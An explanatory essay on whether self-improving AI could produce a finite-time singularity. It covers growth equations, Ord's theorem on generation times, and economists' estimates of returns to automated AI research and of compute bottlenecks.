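Thirty generations of self-improving machines might take a century or a weekend. Mathematicians model such a process with growth equations, which state how fast a quantity grows at each size. From the equation they can tell whether the quantity would level off, grow forever, or reach infinity on a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Ord used this method to study AI systems that help build their successors, and concluded that a finite-time singularity is harder to reach than recent models borrowed from economics suggest.

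### The growth exponent

Let A be the capability of an AI system on some scale, t the time, and dA/dt the speed at which A grows. The standard equation is:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p, which Ord writes as r, determines how much faster A grows as it gets larger. Each doubling of A multiplies its speed of growth by 2^p.

At p = 0, the speed is constant, so A grows linearly. At p = 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed, so A grows exponentially. Exponents between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential. With p = 0.5, for example, A grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed.

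Suppose a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its own size raised to the power p. If p is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, as in the 1960 equation for world population, and the quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. If p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into one year.

A also reaches infinity if the exponent p is barely above 1, but it takes longer. Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year. It reaches infinity after one year with p = 2, after ten years with p = 1.1, and after a hundred years with p = 1.01. Moravec (2003) gave the general formula in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* and found that lowering the exponent towards 1 postpones the date but never removes it.

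In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec first assumed that new ideas multiply one another's effects. He called this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But even when he assumed weaker feedback, with the world's computing power growing only with the square of its knowledge, his equations still reached infinity.

On the Extropians' e-mail list, Finney objected that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. Another member thought the more serious problem was that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Finney's point is sound, but diminishing returns do not necessarily lower the exponent below 1. Even if doubling computing power sped up discovery by only 50 percent,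 the exponent in Moravec's weaker model would be about 1.2.

Economists' models can also produce an exponent above 1. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work, and ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is then slower than exponential. But suppose AI systems do the research and A measures how efficiently they use computers. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same hardware can run. The exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much output rises with the number of researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so it exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Ord points out that because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion of AI labour but does not model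 an explosion of intelligence itself.

### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

The power A^p is only one possible growth law. In the general case, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that turns a size into a speed. At size A, the next small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting size A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

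If this integral converges to a finite number, A reaches infinity at that time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero at every size, or A would stop growing.

If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which eventually exceeds any fixed rate, so A outgrows every exponential. Yet A never reaches infinity on any date, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows very slowly but without limit. Log A grows exponentially, which makes the growth of A double exponential, and each time log A doubles, A is squared. If time is in years, A goes from 10 to 100 in about eight months, to 10,000 in the next eight, and to 100 million in the eight after that. Every squaring takes the same time, and no finite number of squarings reaches infinity.

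The table compares several laws, all starting at 1 with a speed of 1 a year. The last one is Moravec's variant of A log A, adjusted so that it can start at 1.

| Growth law f(A) | A after 5 years | A after 9 years | Reaches infinity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (p = 0) | 6 | 10 | never |
| A^0.5 | 12 | 30 | never |
| A | 148 | 8,103 | never |
| A^1.1 | 1,024 | 10 billion | after 10 years |
| A(1 + log A) | a 65-digit number | a 3,519-digit number | never |

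The curve that never reaches infinity is far above the A^1.1 curve, which does. The A^1.1 curve overtakes it only just before the end of the tenth year, when the time left is too short for any clock to measure. Knowing whether a growth law has a finite-time singularity therefore helps very little in predicting how large A will be next year.

Kurzweil thought A log A more plausible than any power above 1. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes his reasoning from an exchange with Moravec and Vinge. The internet's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value is proportional to n log n. Ord thinks something similar could hold for AI researchers who each learn a little from all the others, but he warns that almost any further drag, such as ideas getting harder to find, could slow growth below this level.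 In the other direction, Moravec found that squaring the logarithmic factor is enough to bring the singularity back.

The double exponential in Kurzweil's 2001 essay also assumes that spending on computers grows at a steady rate, independently of knowledge. Sandberg asks why spending would not rise with knowledge, since knowledge makes the economy richer. He concludes that any such feedback would give Kurzweil's model a finite-time singularity. This is nearly right, but spending that rose only with the logarithm of knowledge would not be enough. Kurzweil's growth rates stay finite largely because he left this feedback out.

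### Why the length of each loop decides the matter

All these equations assume that each gain immediately helps produce the next, but engineers or AI systems have to design, train and test a new system before it can help. Ord compares this to the howl from a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. The volume rises in small jumps, one each time the sound travels from the loudspeaker to the microphone. With the microphone thirty metres away, the jumps would come about a tenth of a second apart.

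Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Here n counts the completed turns of the loop. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. But if every turn takes a year, A is still finite after any number of years. The smooth equation with the same f and starting value reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the stepwise process is only at 2.

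The only way to reach infinity in steps is to complete infinitely many of them in a finite time. That depends on the generation time, which is how long one full turn takes. Write T(n) for the length of the nth turn and ΔA(n) for the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if:

- the generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains ΔA(1) + ΔA(2) + ΔA(3) + … add up to infinity.

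If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many turns finish before any given date, and their finite gains have a finite sum. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never exceeds its starting value plus that total. If the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many turns finish by a definite date, and A passes every finite level before then.

Even if generation times shrink towards zero, infinitely many generations may not fit into a finite time. If the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total grows without limit, although it takes more than 12,000 generations to pass ten years. According to Ord, Moravec found that it isn't enough for the nth generation of machines to be n times as fast as the first, but n² times as fast is more than enough. If the first generation takes two years, all the generations in the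 n² series take about 3.3 years in total.

Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme processes. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after 25 months it has 620 digits. Anyone living through this would call it an explosion, but A never reaches infinity. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches infinity after about a hundred years and seven months, but after ninety years A has gained only about 225, and anyone living through it would hardly notice the growth.

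This limits the reassurance we can take from the theorem. Ord stresses that AI could become dangerously fast without a singularity. A tenfold speedup, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Solomonoff's infinity in four years

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a way for the generation time to shrink. In Ord's simplified version, research doubles computer speed every two years, and then AI systems running on those computers take over the research. After one doubling, the AI systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

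Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a smooth equation and other figures. He counted machines as members of the computer science community and let c be its size, with c = 1 for the human community. The price of computing halved every four years at c = 1 and proportionally faster as c grew. Spending on machines was R a year, where R = 1 would buy a second community in a year at the initial price. From this he derived:

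dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

For large c, this behaves like the law with p = 2. He found that with R = 0.1, c goes to infinity after about eleven years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes less than twice as long, because most of the growth comes from the machines' own research.

Solomonoff did not believe c would really become infinite. He wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations stop being valid as one approaches them, but he still thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold in those eleven years. In his equation, c reaches 100 only about six weeks before it reaches infinity, so his estimate relied on the equation close to the point where, by his own account, such equations usually fail.

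The four-year version also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each needed 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the doublings would take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the process would reach infinity after eight years. If each needed twice as much, the extra speed would only make up for the extra work, and every doubling would take two years.

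Designing, manufacturing and installing chips also takes time, but the twentieth doubling in the four-year series would have to take two minutes. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, which makes computers 32 times as fast after almost four years. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every one after it. With twelve doublings a year, computers become 4,096 times as fast every year. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but it is still exponential and never reaches infinity. If the shortest possible doubling took a year, speed would only double every year from the second doubling on, which is twice the initial pace.

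The length of the shortest possible loop matters a great deal, and it differs widely between kinds of research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the shortest delays in software, which requires training new models, and the longest in chip production, which requires building new factories. Ord's examples range from decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, to months, for a better way of training models. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. But Ord thinks a loop that short would soon run out of improvements, because the model itself stays the same. He considers it very unlikely that the whole process could take arbitrarily little time.

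The often-quoted doubling time can't replace the generation time. If a laboratory released one new system a year, improving on the last by factors of 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, the average doubling time would fall from twelve months to six, then three, then about six weeks, and keep falling towards zero. But the generation time would always be a year, so there would be no finite-time singularity.

### When only the measure goes to infinity

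Suppose a system gets 90 percent of its answers right and improves by one percentage point a month. Engineers may prefer to describe it by the mean time between failures, which here is the average number of answers per mistake. That number starts at 10, rises to 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. It follows a hyperbola with p = 2, although the system's reliability only rose steadily from 90 to 100 percent.

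Ord uses the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remains when the coordinates change. Like the infinity at the event horizon, a singularity in the mean time between failures disappears under a different measure, in this case reliability.

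A widely used measure of AI progress could also become infinite. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete about half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do the benchmark's kind of computer work with perfect reliability, and that it might still be bad at learning on the job or at anything creative. He also doubts that such a measure would help speed up the self-improvement loop, because it is a duration and not a speed.

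Switching to a logarithmic scale does not remove a finite-time singularity. If A goes to infinity on some date, log A does too, though it may stay small until shortly before then. When a hyperbola has reached 1,000, its natural logarithm is only 6.9. Chalmers's problem, that his argument succeeds on one scale and fails on another, is therefore less serious for finite-time singularities than for exponential growth, which becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But the problem remains for scales with a maximum, such as a percentage of correct answers.

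Some measures cover only part of what intelligence involves, and Ord gives computational efficiency as an example. Even with unlimited computing power, he writes, current methods might not train a system to do well at tasks where nobody has a clear way to grade the answers.

### A fast exponential, then a plateau

If generation times have a minimum and capability has a maximum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. Before AI helps much, human research produces exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at the faster pace of machine research. Growth then slows until capability levels off. This sequence assumes that each generation improves capability by about the same percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible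 but does not prove.

Solomonoff's example with a one-month minimum doubling time fits this pattern. Suppose capability cannot rise beyond a billion times its starting level, or about thirty doublings. Growth is faster than exponential for the first five doublings, and the other twenty-five take a month each, so the whole process takes about six years. Even if doublings could take as little as a day, only the first ten would speed up, so a hyperbola would fit the early growth well but would not fit most of the doublings.

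A ceiling alone would disturb the hyperbola much less. Take the p = 2 law, which reaches infinity after a year, and add a term that stops growth at a million:

dA/dt = A²(1 − A/1,000,000)

A now gets halfway to the ceiling about six minutes after it would otherwise have become infinite. A minimum generation time is therefore the more damaging objection to a prediction of hyperbolic growth, because it takes effect long before A gets near any ceiling.

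Ord lists several possible ceilings:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, and could not predict every chaotic system.
- **Resources.** With the best possible hardware and software, a system would still have to make do with the matter and energy within reach.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
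- **The type of software.** The same may hold for the best possible neural network.
- **Training data.** There may be too little information about some subjects, especially about skills that people cannot put into words.
- **The starting point.** Something in the design of the first AI may stop the process before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

He complains that people who discuss intelligence explosions sometimes assume that only the limits of intelligence itself would stop one, and so imagine a practically omniscient result. If a lower limit stops the process, two explosions with different starting points could end at very different levels.

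In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. This is his overall judgement, and the theorem does not imply it.

### What early measurements cannot tell

A system's growth rate can keep rising without its capability becoming infinite at any date. Suppose capability, A, grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after that, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Then A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is eventually faster than any exponential but always finite. The standard equation would wrongly predict infinite capability in finite time, because in that equation the growth rate rises only when p is above 1.

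The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every size up to infinity, so no set of measurements can establish it. A process might follow A² until A reaches a million and then grow exponentially. Another might grow slowly over the whole measured range and speed up later. Ord regards a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against it, but he considers both limited evidence unless there is an independent reason to trust the form of the equation.

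Near the threshold, even the right equation would not help much. If A again starts at 1 with an initial speed of 1 a year, exponents of 0.99, 1 and 1.01 bring it to about 14,000, 22,000 and 38,000 after ten years. Even after growth of more than ten-thousandfold, these figures differ by less than a factor of three, and hardly anyone would claim to measure intelligence that precisely. But with an exponent of 0.99, A eventually falls behind every growing exponential, while with 1.01 it reaches infinity at year 100.

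Some economists rule infinity out from the start. Sandberg describes a paper in which a growth law counts as plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and never drops to zero at a finite date in the past. If knowledge A grows at a rate proportional to A^p, only p = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that no abstract model has to hold for all time. Newton's law of gravity also gives infinite forces at zero distance, but physicists still use it where it works. He would judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present.

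Generation times are easier to observe than the long-run course of a curve. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report how long their loops currently take, especially for the two main stages of training a model. These reports would show how far the loop has shortened and whether it has stopped shortening, though they could not prove that a singularity is coming.

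## How strong the feedback in AI research is

Growth equations alone can't show whether AI research would keep speeding itself up, because two effects work against each other. Better software gives a company more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same computers, but each further improvement tends to take more research than the last. Since 2025 several economists have tried to measure which effect is stronger. They mostly consider a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware and human staff stay fixed, because a company can use better software almost immediately but may wait years for better chips.

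### Returns to research

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three other economists published an influential study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. They found that fields as different as farming, medicine and computer chips needed more and more research to sustain the same percentage rate of progress. Across the American economy, research effort had to double about every thirteen years to keep growth steady.

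Research can still produce large gains when ideas get harder to find. Thorstad cited an eighteenfold growth in chip research between 1971 and 2014, which is about four doublings. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Economists call the ratio of the second number to the first, here about 5, the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times a technology's output per unit of input doubles when the cumulative research behind it doubles. Even with r at 5, chips did not improve explosively, because people did the research and a better chip doesn't produce more engineers.

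If AI systems did the research, more efficient software would let the same computers run more researchers. Suppose a company doubles its cumulative research. Doubling it again requires twice as much new research. With r = 2, the first doubling makes the software four times as efficient, so the company can run four times as many AI researchers and the second doubling takes less time. With r = 0.5, the automated staff grows by only 41 percent and the second doubling takes longer. With r = 1, the staff doubles, so the second doubling takes as long as the first.

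*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that Bloom's group defined r as λ/β. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.7, doubling the staff speeds up progress by only about 62 percent. If β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.7, then with a fixed staff, each doubling of software efficiency cuts its percentage growth rate by 38 percent. The growth exponent p equals 1 + λ − β, so it is above 1 exactly when r is.

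### Estimates from past progress

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every eight months and research effort doubles every twelve, r is 1.5.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects evidence on efficiency from several fields. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and the cost of running a model of given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. The training figure excludes improvements developers make after training, while the cost figure includes cheaper hardware. Eth and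 Davidson use a doubling time of six months, roughly midway between the two. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put r above 1.

The strength of the feedback depends a lot on the field. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms in general, which found that nearly half of all types had barely become more efficient on large problems over several decades. Shortly after their report appeared, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* called the evidence on returns to software research inconclusive.

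Other researchers have tried to measure this feedback in individual fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, while Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both vision and language models. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI compared their results with his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, dated 27 October 2026.

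| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

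Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies wholly above it. 

Whether r is above or below 1 can also depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli puts growth in efficiency at 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 is one doubling, and growth in the staff of leading AI companies at 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07. If computing power for experiments also counts as research effort, inputs grow by about 1.15 a year and r falls to 0.8. If research and engineering staff across the whole sector are counted instead, inputs grow by only about 23 percent a year and r is more than 4.

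The figure for efficiency is even less certain. Tadepalli averages four studies, giving most weight to one that infers efficiency from falling prices. Another of the four, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps enormously in large training runs but little in small ones. In a software intelligence explosion the supply of computers does not grow, so gains of this kind might stop. If only the factor of 2.6 counted, r would be about 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic, since a company with today's computers already works at a very large scale, where a new design could still help. Still, nobody has yet measured r with computing power held fixed, as it would be in such an explosion.

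### From r to a date

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used such estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. Their co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier work.

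Chan and colleagues first estimated how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On research tasks that ran for up to eight hours, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of twenty million researchers, which the group says could be off by a factor of ten either way. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

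They then supposed that AI does all the research. Ho and Whitfill's figures, averaged over three areas of AI, give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is nearly 1.4. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

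The date is less certain than it looks because it depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since people working in parallel get in one another's way. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speedup then takes about 32 months. An estimate of r can therefore suggest whether progress would accelerate, but the speed depends on the separate values of λ and β.

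The group also lists reasons why the real r might differ from the estimates. Researchers estimated it over years when computing power was growing quickly, so they may have credited software with gains that came from bigger computers. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who had published in a field, which could mislead in either direction. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main stage of training, such as better tools, and this could make them too low.

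### When some of the work stays slow

The discussion of r so far assumes that AI can do all AI research. If AI can do only part of it, the bottleneck rule behind Thorstad's objection applies. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous but doesn't speed up the other ten. The project then takes ten days, a tenfold speedup. If AI only makes the 90 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, a speedup of about fivefold.

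The limit on the overall speedup rises as the slow part of the work shrinks. If one percent of the work can't be sped up, the greatest possible speedup is a hundredfold. The limit also rises if researchers can find ways around the slow work. A laboratory short of experienced people to choose the best experiment, for example, might run many cheap ones and keep whichever succeeds.

In Tadepalli's model, once AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output can reach at most this multiple of what the human staff could do alone:

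1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the familiar limit of a factor of ten holds only at σ = 0, where researchers have no way around the slow tasks. At Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, the limit is a factor of about 370. But nobody has measured σ for AI research, and Tadepalli borrowed that value from a model of how AI would affect the economy.

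Tadepalli built this model because he doubts the assumption that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead separates capability, the number of tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each computer does on those tasks. The human bottleneck still limits progress if only efficiency improves, while improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more tasks without adding any researchers. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

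His efficiency returns are the 1.07 in the table. He estimates capability returns in several steps:

1. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. Better software accounts for about 46 percent of that growth, and larger training runs for the rest.
3. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon brings about 60 percent of the remaining hours of human work within reach of AI.
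4. From this he calculates how fast the limit set by human work would rise, and compares it with the growth in research staff.

The result is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so each doubling of research would raise the limit about elevenfold. The third step is the weakest. Tadepalli fitted the pattern to just 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took people 18.5 hours. Much of the research that decides whether a new model works takes weeks or months, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues that far. When he started the fit at one hour instead, each doubling brought in only about 30 percent of the remaining work.

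He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. In 49 percent of them, both returns were above 1. Efficiency alone fell short in 37 percent, capability alone in 7 percent, and both in another 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. His more useful finding is that the rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs together. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

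His model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be the largest obstacle. If AI became much better than any human at choosing which research to pursue, the model would count that only as a gain in efficiency. It also assumes that AI never takes over research completely. Leaving out computing power makes an explosion look more likely than it is, and the other two assumptions probably make it look less likely.

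In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) studied a wider loop, in which other sectors also do research and a richer economy pays for more of it. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a finite-time singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's condition on capability, but both results depend on automation continuing to spread at a rate nobody can yet confirm.

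### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI researchers need a great deal of computing to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its models. Most of the rest went to experiments and other training that never reached a public product. Twenty million automated researchers would themselves need computers to run on, and they would have to share whatever computers remained for their experiments.

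*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, examines whether abundant AI labour could make up for scarce computing. Computing gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay at different rates in different years and companies. If companies respond by switching heavily from researchers to computing, each can replace the other, and AI labour could make up for the shortage. If companies keep the same proportions whatever the price, each researcher needs a certain amount of computing, and extra researchers are useless without it.

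Two versions of the analysis gave opposite results on whether labour can replace computing in AI research. The first counted all computing used for research and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that labour can replace computing quite easily. The second measured computing by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and its estimate was −0.10. A value below zero makes no economic sense, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that research needs labour and computing in fixed proportions. In that case, a software intelligence explosion would stall for lack of experiments.

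The strength of the feedback depends partly on whether a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, and better methods might let them predict more. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and the transformer had much less of an advantage at small scale.

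A few months earlier, Eth and Davidson had argued that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more and more experiments. This helps if small experiments stay informative. Chan and colleagues point out that it doesn't help if experiments must keep up with the largest models, because the same advance makes those models more powerful too, and the gap between them and the experiments stays as wide as before.

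Training time also limits how quickly one generation of models can follow another. The longest runs last three months or more, and developers can avoid that delay only if they can improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would slow progress.

Data could also run short, but in programming and mathematics an AI can attempt a problem, check the answer by computer and learn from the result. AI research is partly like this, since a program can measure whether a change reduced the computation needed for training. In biology, though, the check may require a slow and expensive experiment on living cells.

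### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI systems already do a good deal of the work of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is handing over a growing share of this work to AI, but it also says "We are not there yet" about a system that designs its own successor. According to figures from Anthropic that Chan and colleagues cite, AI's share of approved code at the company rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that its model Claude "leads", or does with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

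Anthropic got the second figure by sorting the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by the staff time they take, and rating how far AI had automated each. It used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check them. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean research has become much faster. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would speed up by only 35 percent under the bottleneck rule. AI also helps people with the other 74 percent, so the actual effect could be larger.

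Employees report bigger gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported a figure of about four for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools of 2026 are far stronger, but they would not necessarily make programmers better at judging their own speed.

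Cunningham and colleagues used reports like these to ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. Past trends suggest that each additional point requires about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. They also assumed that r is 1, since efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. On that assumption, if the company doesn't add staff or computers, each point must make research at least 15 percent more productive to keep the next point from taking longer. From the speedups that engineers reported, they calculated that each point since the arrival of coding agents has raised research productivity by about 9 percent.

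By this estimate, the loop has about three-fifths of the strength it needs, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger. But the threshold depends on r. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would drop to about 8 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. That substitution is rough, because Ho and Whitfill count only people as research effort, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also count computing. There is also a reason to think r may be lower. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

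In a METR note (2026), two of the authors called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that the loop has not yet reached the threshold, but they expect newer systems to be close to it. They add that if the time horizon keeps doubling about every three months, AI would be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also note that GPT-6, OpenAI's new model, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

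All these authors want better data, and AI companies could supply much of it. No company publishes how it divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could at least ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. A company could also randomly vary how much staff and computing each team gets, to test directly whether labour can replace computing, though this would be expensive.

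### How far the acceleration would go

Even if the optimistic figures are right and r starts well above 1, this doesn't imply unlimited capability, because r describes current returns and would change as software improved. Chan and colleagues write that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* makes the same point with an S-curve, though nobody has measured where the curve bends.

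The tenfold speedup in progress that Chan and colleagues calculate could happen even if the limit on software efficiency is not far off. It takes nine doublings, which make software 512 times as efficient. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The speedup could therefore follow a gain no larger than the one developers made in those seven years. This makes the forecast more believable but also less grand, since a gain of similar size since 2019 has not brought AI anywhere near unlimited powers.

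Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the size and speed of a software intelligence explosion. They considered how much faster research would go once AI took it over, how r would change, and how much room software has left to improve. They guessed that an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. Three years of progress in one would alarm any government that had to respond to it, but on these figures the typical explosion would end well before the point where further limits hardly matter.

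The feedback could also end early because AI improves only some parts of the process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing. If AI eliminates the computing needed for one step but cannot improve the other, the whole process becomes twice as efficient and then stops improving. Researchers might mistake this short period of rapid acceleration for the start of something much larger. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

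A longer acceleration might still be narrow. AI could become superhuman at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can score every attempt, without improving nearly as fast at work where good data are scarce and results take years to judge. Cunningham and colleagues show that the feedback loop can continue with only the narrow ability. Software could then improve explosively with little effect on the rest of the economy.

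## How much of the world greater intelligence could change

An intelligence explosion would lead to the powers transhumanists expect only if greater intelligence also brought control over bodies and matter fairly quickly. The most familiar reason to believe it would is what human intelligence has already done.

### From gorillas to superpowers

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people do with their forests. Bostrom uses this comparison in *Superintelligence* to suggest that humanity's fate could one day depend on a machine.

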